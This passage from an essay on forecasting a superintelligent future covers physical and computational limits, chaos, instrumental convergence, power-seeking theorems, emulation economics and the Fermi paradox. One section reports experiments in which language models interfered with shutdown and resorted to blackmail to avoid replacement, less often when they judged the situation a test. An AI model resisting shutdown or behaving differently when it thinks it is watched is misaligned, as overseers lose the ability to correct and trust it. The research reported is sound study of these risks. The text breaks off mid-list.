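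One kilogram of matter could apparently do more operations each second than the number of bit erasures the Sun's whole output could power. This is possible only because almost none of the laptop's operations would erase anything. It would still have to discard its errors, and Lloyd calculated that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, this would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. A less extreme design that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter might manage 10^40 operations a second.

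Lloyd warns that we may never reach these limits. The true limits may also be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits how accurate any clock can be, which would reduce Lloyd's bound a thousandfold for a computer that works on many things at once and a billionfold for one that works step by step. This argument combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and physicists don't yet have a tested theory that combines them.

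### Problems that stay hard

Mathematics also limits what any intelligence can do. Besides the halting problem, Nielsen mentioned the classification of topological spaces. In four or more dimensions, no single procedure can determine, for every pair of shapes, whether one can be stretched and bent into the other. Such theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but they leave open how many cases a superior mind could settle by other means, and it might never encounter a pair it couldn't settle.

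Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. The time hierarchy theorem, which dates from 1965, shows that computers with more time can solve problems that computers with less time can't. It implies that for some problems the number of steps must grow exponentially with the size of the question. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who can force a win in chess is one of these problems, if the board and the number of pieces can be as large as we like.

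Suppose that solving a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and each step takes one erasure. The Sun-powered computer could solve a problem of size 156 in a second and one of size 181 in a year. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have reached a size of about 215. Doubling its power would increase the size it could solve in a given time by one.

But the theorem about chess concerns perfect play on boards that keep growing. It doesn't apply to the ordinary board of 64 squares, and Stockfish beats every human player without playing perfectly. The difficulty of finding perfect answers to all questions may not much hinder an agent that needs a good answer to a particular one.

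Nielsen also claimed that computer scientists had proved a problem called Succinct Circuit Value too hard even for quantum computers. The ordinary circuit value problem is easy. You get a diagram of connected logic gates and the inputs, and work through it gate by gate to find the output. In the succinct version, you get only a small circuit that describes the large one. It takes a gate's number as input and outputs what that gate does and where its inputs come from. With 100-digit binary numbers, a description that fits on a few pages can specify a circuit of 10^30 gates. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) describes many questions about networks that become much harder in the same way.

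For conventional computers Nielsen was right. Succinct Circuit Value is among the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, so by the time hierarchy theorem no conventional program can solve it efficiently. ("Efficiently" here means in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question.)

The quantum half of his claim appears to be unproven. Quantum computers can efficiently solve everything in BPP, the class of problems that a conventional computer can solve efficiently if it may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error. So a proof that Succinct Circuit Value is too hard for quantum computers would also show that EXP and BPP are different. Nearly all experts believe they are, but the survey *Hardness as randomness* describes their equality as implausible and still open. *On the works of Avi Wigderson*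 (2023) reports that nobody had found a better general limit on BPP than exponential time. *NE is not NP Turing Reducible to Nonexpoentially Dense NP Sets* (2010) calls separating BPP even from NEXP, which contains EXP, a fundamental open problem and says it will take a new kind of proof.

Nielsen's argument still works with a different example. Programmers use search patterns to find text. If these patterns can include an abbreviation for "repeat this part twice", deciding whether two of them match exactly the same strings takes memory that grows exponentially with their length. But a conventional computer could reproduce any efficient quantum computation, though very slowly, with a modest amount of memory. So no quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently in general.

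### Twelve bounces

Even unlimited computing power can't make up for imprecise measurements in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three discs with a radius of 2 centimetres stand 5 centimetres apart on a flat, frictionless table. The player launches a ball between them and wants it to bounce from disc to disc for as long as possible.

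Suppose the ball is off course by a small distance *x* when it reaches a disc of radius R. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least *x*/R, and the bounce doubles this to 2*x*/R. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disc, the error is at least

2L/R × *x*,

or 5*x* with these measurements. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, about 244 million. An error the width of an atom has then grown to 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to miss a disc completely. Nobody can do much better by measuring more finely, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

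Better instruments therefore extend the forecast only a little. If errors grew tenfold with each bounce, a measurement a billion times more accurate would extend the forecast by nine bounces. With fivefold growth, it would add nearly thirteen. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives a more familiar example from weather forecasting, where, after about ten days, detailed simulations did worse than historical averages for the same place.

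Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in those statistics that we have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics can themselves change chaotically. Heninger and Johnson suspect that this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they say nobody yet knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

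### Steering instead of forecasting

The pinball argument assumes that the player cannot touch the ball after launching it. If she could nudge it after every bounce, she would need to aim only to within a millimetre, since the error would grow to about 5 millimetres before she corrected it. She could keep the ball in play indefinitely, much as fast control systems hold the chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor. AI Impacts observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back.

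Chaos can even help an agent that can intervene, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used the sensitive gravitational dynamics near the Earth and Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. An agent can also replace a system it can't predict. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding a year ahead can hire a tent without knowing whether it will rain.

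The same reasoning weakens the hope that chaos in the brain would protect people from manipulation. A salesman can steer a conversation without foreseeing all of it, by watching the customer's face and changing his approach. But steering requires sensors, a means of acting on the system, and reactions fast enough to correct errors before they grow. A superintelligence that could keep a pinball in play might be unable to nudge a hurricane, and it would find it harder to steer anything that a capable rival was also steering.

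### What a mind can learn by changing itself

Steering and improving at prediction both depend on a supply of fresh data. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

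To find out how recalcitrant prediction is, Benthall treats a mind as a user of Bayes' theorem,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. The mind can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can do the calculation more accurately, until the answer is exact.
- It can do the calculation faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
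- It could start with better prior probabilities, P(H). But these represent whatever it believes before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
- It can get better data, but that means interacting with the world.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60 per cent of the time. After six heads in ten tosses, Bayes' theorem gives a 55 per cent probability that the coin is biased. A mind that had rewritten itself a thousand times would still calculate 55 per cent without more tosses. The philosopher Max More made a similar point in the 1998 debate, writing that very fast minds would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results.

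Benthall's limits are real, but some may be very far away. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most interesting problems, so a mind might become far faster and more accurate before it reached those limits. Old data can also contain much more than anybody has noticed. Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse by studying Tycho Brahe's existing observations. Benthall's argument also covers only self-modification, whereas a mind with money or robots could buy hardware and run experiments. He concedes that the case against an intelligence explosion isn't decisive, and that how hard it is to get data and hardware depends on the mind's surroundings.

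### Futures that remain

Arguments like Nielsen's rule out some futures but don't show which of the remaining ones to expect. Landauer's principle, for example, is consistent with both a solar system full of computers and one where everybody died out in 2100. The speed of light limits how early anything could arrive, but it doesn't set a latest time by which we would be warned, and we can't use it to predict whether any civilisation will set out for the stars.

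Bounds also fail when the physics behind them turns out to be incomplete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for as long as 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it hot. He allowed for sources "now unknown to us", and nuclear fusion turned out to be one. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin's estimate was wrong because his list of energy sources was incomplete, but the principle that energy is conserved survived. The ban on signalling into the past seems safer than an estimate of what a Dyson sphere could do, since it doesn't depend on a list of known devices. The theorems about computation can be proved without physics, but they limit real machines only if nature permits no kind of computing more powerful than the kinds they cover.

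These limits also don't refute the unpredictability thesis as Bostrom stated it, since he made an exception for what we might deduce directly from physics. Nielsen himself called such constraints "arguably not so interesting" and wasn't sure we could say much about social, political and economic institutions. To predict those, we would need to know something about what the new minds will want and have to compete for.

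## What goals and competition let us predict

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom tried to forecast what a superior civilisation will do from what its members want.

### The track hypothesis

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligences or posthumans will have the technology to make the world fit their wishes closely.
2. People will create these minds or become them, so the minds will have their creators' values unless somebody makes a serious mistake.
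3. The minds won't later change their most basic values.
4. Only a few values are plausible candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people hold when the first superintelligence appears.
5. Each value picks out a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever it favours, and the world will probably settle into one of these states.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events got onto one of the tracks, they would follow it to the end. A forecaster who didn't know which value would win could still list a few possible futures and estimate the probability of each. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that the distant future may even be easier to predict than the near future, much as the airport passenger could foresee his arrival but not the turns on the way.

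In the second premise, wrong values arise by accident. Researchers training AI systems have since produced many small accidents of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. The game correctly rewarded it for opening chests, but the agent also learned to value the keys, which had accompanied the reward during training. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such failures come mostly from very simple systems and are far too mild to show that a superintelligence would have disastrous aims.

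Even if creators pass on their values, few people have values that anyone could maximise. A woman who cares about her children, music and fairness doesn't want a universe packed with as much music as possible. If the first superintelligence inherited a mixture like hers, many worlds would suit it, and knowing its values would help us predict the future much less than Bostrom's fifth step suggests.

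In support of the third premise, Bostrom denied that a sufficiently intelligent mind would rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was turning matter into park benches. It would expect fewer benches if it stopped wanting them, which gives it a reason to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this on the grounds that an agent that drops its goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. The argument works for the moment of change, but it seems weaker for changes an agent sees coming. If the bench-builder learns on Monday that it will lose interest in benches on Friday, it still wants benches on Monday, and preventing the change is a way to get them.

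An agent can also have reasons to change its own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself value keeping contracts so that others will make deals with it. So although we can reasonably expect an agent that can control its own development to keep its values stable, we can't be certain that it will.

### Useful for almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that we can predict some of an AI system's behaviour without knowing its goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off, and it would play better with more computing power. Omohundro expected that, unless its designers took precautions, the robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire more hardware.

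In 2012 Bostrom turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as preserving themselves, keeping their goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he was right, we might be able to predict much of what a superintelligence does even if we know little about its final goals.

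His statement of the second thesis moves from what would help an agent to what it will probably pursue, and two philosophers have objected to that step. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational for an agent whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Thorstad adds that predictions of catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to Thorstad too, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

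### Counting possible rewards

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents that move between a finite number of states, each of which gives a certain reward. Their measure of an agent's power in a state *s* is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. V(s) is the total value of the best plan that starts in *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The average is over all the sets of rewards that the agent might have, weighted by their probability.

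Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three exits. Each exit leads to a final state, which the agent can never leave, and being switched off is also a final state. If the reward for each final state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the formula gives the switched-off state a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

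There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. The highest reward is for being switched off in 6 of them and for one of the room's exits in the other 18. A patient agent should therefore enter the room in three quarters of the cases.

Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds more generally. Suppose the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Then the first choice is at least as likely to be best under most ways of reassigning the rewards. Since being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one future, most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

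The theorems assume that the agent knows its surroundings and always finds the best plan. They also count every reassignment of the rewards equally, which is the target of two of Thorstad's objections. In the first, he replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the machine only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine final states and the room has three, the same counting favours Dreamland in three quarters of cases. Accepting that result would mean that we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do, even in the original example.

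Secondly, facts about reassigned rewards don't explain how a particular agent came to have its own rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Listing more crimes against her, and more value systems that favour them, doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. This seems right, and it means we should ask how training shapes an agent's values rather than count the values it could have had. The theorems leave open how often training will produce an agent that accepts being switched off.

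### What random desires would favour

Gallow gives the thesis a more generous test. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts she would be more likely to choose than by chance alone. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources.

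The first bias is the least obvious. Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others leads to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. If her liking for each of the five outcomes is a random number from 0 to 1, the certain option is best for her about 38 per cent of the time, slightly more than a third. Averaging two random numbers tends to give something near the middle, so the gambles are less often the best. (They are also less often the worst.)

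A plan to seize power may open up many later choices, but it also leaves a great deal to chance. Gallow says he has no idea whether the bias toward keeping choices open or the bias against leaving things to chance would be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Someone who wants a yacht gets more power from a fortune than from a wide circle of friends, but the reverse is true of someone who wants to be elected mayor. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything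 could have both the yacht and the election. We may therefore be able to predict little about most machines from the thesis, but much more about a superintelligence without serious rivals.

Other critics doubt that a superior mind would have one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that biological intelligence isn't organised around a single goal, and that language models learn from texts that express many different human aims. An agent with many aims might still want resources for most of them, but some of its other aims could restrain it, as Thorstad's respect for the law does.

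### Models that avoided being switched off

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) describes experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, as real-world confirmation of instrumental convergence. Palisade gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7.

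Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under instructions it considered clear, and that small changes in wording made a large difference.

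In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed sixteen models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, sometimes after acknowledging that this was wrong. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

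These results count against relying on what a model says about itself. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. The models that resorted to blackmail could give good moral reasons too. But the experiments don't show how often a far stronger system would behave this way. Such a system might understand its instructions better, which would remove some failures, but it might also recognise tests better, which would hide others. Researchers designed both experiments to provoke such behaviour, so the percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. The experiments do show that a system can resist shutdown to finish a task even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

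### Predicting crowds instead of minds

An observer can sometimes predict what a population will do without knowing any member's goals. The economist Gary Becker made an argument of this kind in 1962. If many shoppers each divide £100 at random between bread and everything else, they spend an average of £50 on bread, which buys 25 loaves at £2 each but only 12.5 at £4. They buy less bread when the price rises, even though none of them considers the price, because nobody can spend more than they have.

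Selection allows similar predictions. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a type that doubles in number every month, while the rest double every two months. After 40 months the two types will be about equally common, and after another 40 the fast type will outnumber the slow one by about a million to one. To predict which type will dominate, an observer needs to know only how quickly each multiplies. In the email discussion with colleagues, Finney suggested that reasoning from selection and evolution might be one of the simple things we could get right about posthumans.

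Competition can help us predict how superintelligent minds will behave only if they differ from one another, pass their differences on and compete for something scarce, and if no one is powerful enough to stop the process. In 1998 Bostrom thought that if there were many competing agents, we could predict some of their behaviour by assuming economic rationality, but he suspected that there might not be many. Forecasters therefore need some idea of whether to expect one agent or many, because they would have to know the goals of a single agent that controlled everything but could rely more on competition if there were many rivals.

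### The Age of Em

Hanson worked out the competitive case in most detail in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make ems within about a century, before they can build human-level AI in any other way, and that governments do little to restrict them. The central argument then goes like this:

1. Copying an em takes moments, so one trained worker can soon become a million trained workers. Each copy costs only as much as the computer it runs on.
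2. Suppose running an em costs $2,000 a year and its job pays $50,000. Somebody can profit by making another copy to compete for the work, and people continue to do so until the wage is close to $2,000.
3. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages, so they must live on investments, pensions or charity.
4. The number of ems grows for as long as another copy can earn its keep, eventually into the trillions. Employers want the most productive workers, so most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people.
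5. The economy grows much faster, because factories can now make workers as well as machines.

The fifth step depends on what limits growth today. If a third of national income goes to the owners of capital, a standard economic model implies that doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26 per cent, because there aren't enough extra people to use them. If the number of workers doubles too, output doubles. The speed of growth then depends on how quickly factories can turn out more factories and computers. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every month or so. At one doubling a month, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year. He was more cautious in the 1998 email discussion, where he wrote that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the rate of the time, it might double only every two years.

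Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. He thinks the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though typical ems would experience this as a thousand years or more.

Ems start out as copies of humans, so Hanson can use what psychologists and economists know about people. This makes ems an unusually favourable case for forecasting. They are faster and more numerous than we are, but as individuals they have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. The wage argument could apply to much stranger minds, as long as they compete for paid work and are cheap to copy, but Hanson's chapters on friendship, romance and religion among ems could not.

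Emulations look much less likely to come first now than they did in 2016, since no one has yet emulated even a worm, while language models already do a good deal of paid work. This affects the book's details more than its economics. Bostrom argued in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003) that any human-level AI program would be cheap to copy, so a great number might exist soon after the first.

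Critics have also questioned how human ems would remain. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2016 review that an economy under such competitive pressure would edit its workers or replace them with something less like people. The economist Bryan Caplan thought buyers would prefer docile ems and treat them as slaves. Both criticisms use Hanson's reasoning about competition against his picture of a recognisable society. His picture seems most vulnerable here, because stronger selection gives us less reason to expect the winners to keep traits that don't help them compete.

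The wage prediction also depends on politics. A government could limit copying or tax the owners of ems, and ems copied from the same person might find it easier than human workers to agree not to undercut one another. Hanson offers his account as a baseline for what happens if nobody intervenes, but each further assumption makes the whole account less likely to be right.

### Slower than thought

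Hanson's economy can double in a month only if factories, power stations and laws keep up. In 1998 Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought these would change too slowly. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of other people, firms and machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because firms first had to reorganise their work. He thought computer scientists found sudden and total change easier to believe in than economists did.

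Vinge doubted that old institutions would slow change for long. In his reply to Sandberg's comment, he predicted an era of "instant" infrastructure, in which new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had invested in the old ones. He also thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on those who stayed behind.

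The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument much like More's in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations change their structure and rules to fit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

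Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people don't always wait for their organisations. Many doctors and lawyers started using chatbots before anyone had approved them. A new firm made up mostly of AI systems would also have no old buildings or habits to change, and its competitors would have to adapt or lose business. In 2003, Bostrom had answered a similar objection from the sociologist Steve Fuller, who argued that history depends on what a critical mass of ordinary, reasonably prosperous people can use. Bostrom replied that a few AIs could affect everyone through their inventions, such as machines that make further machines cheaply.

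The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the forecasters agreed that an AI able to match the best humans at everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed, largely about whether it would arrive soon. The argument from institutions is therefore strongest for the early years, when humans still run most of them. Even then, it can help forecasters judge whether change will take four years or forty, but not what the change will be.

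### Into space

In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. One reason is that matter and energy are useful for almost any large goal. Another is that if many civilisations or factions compete, those that expand will end up with most of the territory, even if nearly everyone prefers to stay at home.

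An advanced civilisation seems fairly likely to be able to expand through space. Bostrom proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He added that they wouldn't necessarily use those capabilities. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a civilisation could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy with about six hours of the Sun's energy output, so the energy needed might not discourage anyone.

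But if superior civilisations spread like this, it is odd that we see none. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. Colonists travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

Bostrom rejected, with some reason, Vinge's suggestion that other civilisations might be so strange that we have no way to interact with them. Strangeness could explain why nobody answers our signals, but not why nobody has taken the Sun's energy. It would also have to keep almost every civilisation quiet. If a thousand civilisations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of going undetected, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 23,000.

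Vinge himself weakened the suggestion in his replies to the commentators. He imagined that superintelligences might prefer to live on neutron stars, where they could exchange data faster, but noted that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain in places like ours. He also thought self-destruction would explain the silence better than the singularity would.

### What an empty sky is evidence of

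Astronomers have looked for some of the signs that expansion should leave. A civilisation that used most of the light in its galaxy would have to release that energy as heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies, which found none where more than 85 per cent of the starlight was clearly being released as heat.

This doesn't refute Bostrom's prediction, since there may have been nobody to expand. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that scientists know very little about how often life begins or becomes intelligent. When they accounted for this uncertainty, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Our existence is weak evidence of how common intelligent life is, because we would find ourselves on an inhabited planet whether it is common or rare. As Bostrom (2000) wrote in a message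 to an email list, a second example in our neighbourhood would be much stronger evidence that intelligent life is common.

The silence counts somewhat against expansion. Suppose we start with even odds that superior civilisations expand visibly, and a 40 per cent chance that at least one arose early enough and near enough for us to notice. The chance of an empty sky is then 60 per cent if they expand and 100 per cent if they don't, so seeing one should reduce our confidence in expansion from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Somebody who thought that others had almost certainly existed nearby should lose much more confidence in expansion.

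Fast expansion also partly explains why we wouldn't see it, because the faster the colonists travel, the less time there is to notice them before they arrive. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts to expand at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Light from the start of the expansion takes a billion years to reach us, and the colonists arrive about 110 million years later. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they arrive only about 10 million years after the light.

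Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson made this idea part of a mathematical model in 2021. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents new civilisations from arising there. The model has three parameters, each of which they estimate from something we can observe:

- The chance that a planet has produced such a civilisation grows as a power of time. If life has to get past six very unlikely steps, the chance after twice the time is 2^6, or 64, times larger. They base the number of steps on the history of life on Earth.
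- They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as typical of when they begin.
- They estimate the speed of expansion from our failure to see any. If the civilisations were slow, we would probably see some large regions that they had changed.

The model could also explain why humans seem to have appeared early. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so we might expect most civilisations to arise much later than ours. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe first, newcomers have to appear before that happens. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that if we expand too, we might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

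The model makes Bostrom's prediction compatible with what we see, but it assumes that some civilisations expand, so it isn't independent evidence for the prediction. Its explanation of why we appeared so early also depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support complex life, which nobody knows. The model doesn't rule out strange and quiet civilisations of the kind Vinge imagined. But if more than about one in ten thousand quiet civilisations ever becomes grabby, its estimates imply that we shouldn't expect even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy.

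If grabby civilisations expand more slowly, and make changes too subtle for astronomers to have noticed yet, the model predicts that the edges of their territories should appear in the sky as long circular arcs.

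## Where forecasting fails: theory and track record

A discovery nobody has made yet could overturn either Bostrom's forecast of colonies spreading through space or Hanson's forecast of wages among ems. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the possibility of such discoveries ruled out any scientific forecast of the course of history.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws and that we can use them to foresee its next stages, as Marx foresaw the end of capitalism. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had long considered historicism a poor method, and in his preface of 1957 he announced that he had now refuted it. The heart of the refutation is short:

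1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.

He found the second step convincing in itself, since anyone who could anticipate today what we will learn tomorrow would already know it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus couldn't allow for advances in farming and birth control that nobody had made yet.

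The second step holds for only some discoveries. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted the content of quantum mechanics, because predicting it would have meant discovering it. But we often know the possible answers to a question before we know the right one. A chemist who sends a sample to a laboratory can't say whether it contains arsenic, but she knows she will learn either that it does or that it doesn't, and she may already have a good estimate of the odds. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues does something similar when it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it will settle later. Even without knowing the solution to a problem, people can also have good reason to expect that someone will find it.

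Popper accepted part of this. He said his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and still allows predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought most predictions in natural science have this form. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society.

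Popper's argument applies to every century in which people learn things, so it isn't specific to the singularity. A superior civilisation would mainly change the rate of discovery. A forecast about society that stays useful for ten years at today's rate would stay useful for less than four days if discoveries came a thousand times faster, though discoveries that depend on slow experiments wouldn't speed up that much. Faster discovery is a better argument for Vinge's wall than his analogies with animals, but it only makes the future gradually harder to foresee, and it doesn't affect forecasts that new knowledge is unlikely to change.

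### Forecasts that their subject can read

McDonough adds that Marx helped make his own forecast fail, because capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices in time. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck did something similar in the 1880s when he introduced sickness insurance and pensions, partly to draw workers away from the socialists.

Philosophers have a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a lamp reads a card at noon, then stays off if the card says "on" and comes on if it says "off". The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could foresee the whole future. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if such an intelligence, knowing the position and momentum of every particle, had to reveal its forecast to a device like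 the lamp. It would have no correct card to show, even though the lamp is a simple machine that does nothing at random.

Philosophers disagree about how much the paradox of predictability shows. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox is deeper than existing solutions imply. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The lamp seems to support the second view because anyone who keeps her forecast to herself can easily predict what it will do, and the same is true of the program that contradicts its own predictions.

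A forecast that everyone reads can still be right if people's reactions change gradually with the forecast. Suppose a bar has a hundred regulars who dislike crowds, and that when the owner announces that he expects *x* customers, 90 − *x*/2 of them turn up. If he announces 80, he gets 50, and if he announces 20, he gets 80. But if he announces 60, he gets 60. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Their result doesn't apply to the lamp, because the lamp jumps from one state to the other.

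A superior mind could read our forecasts about it, but it would need a reason to prove them wrong. An opponent who correctly forecast Deep Blue's next move could use that forecast, so a machine that knew of it might do better to play a different move. But a forecast that the machine will win gives it no reason to lose. Self-defeating forecasts are therefore most likely when the agent is competing with the forecasters.

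Warnings are difficult to grade because people act on them. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000. Programmers spent several years correcting the software, and very little went wrong. The warning was meant to prompt those corrections, so the lack of serious failures doesn't show that it was wrong.

### What no predictor can infer

The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits for any predictor that is part of the universe it is predicting. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from what observation, prediction and memory have in common. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version, which has four ingredients:

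- *U* is the set of all possible histories of the universe, and *u* is one of them.
- X(u) is the way someone has set up the predictor in history *u*, including the question they asked it.
- Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.
- Γ(u) is the thing we want to know, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon.

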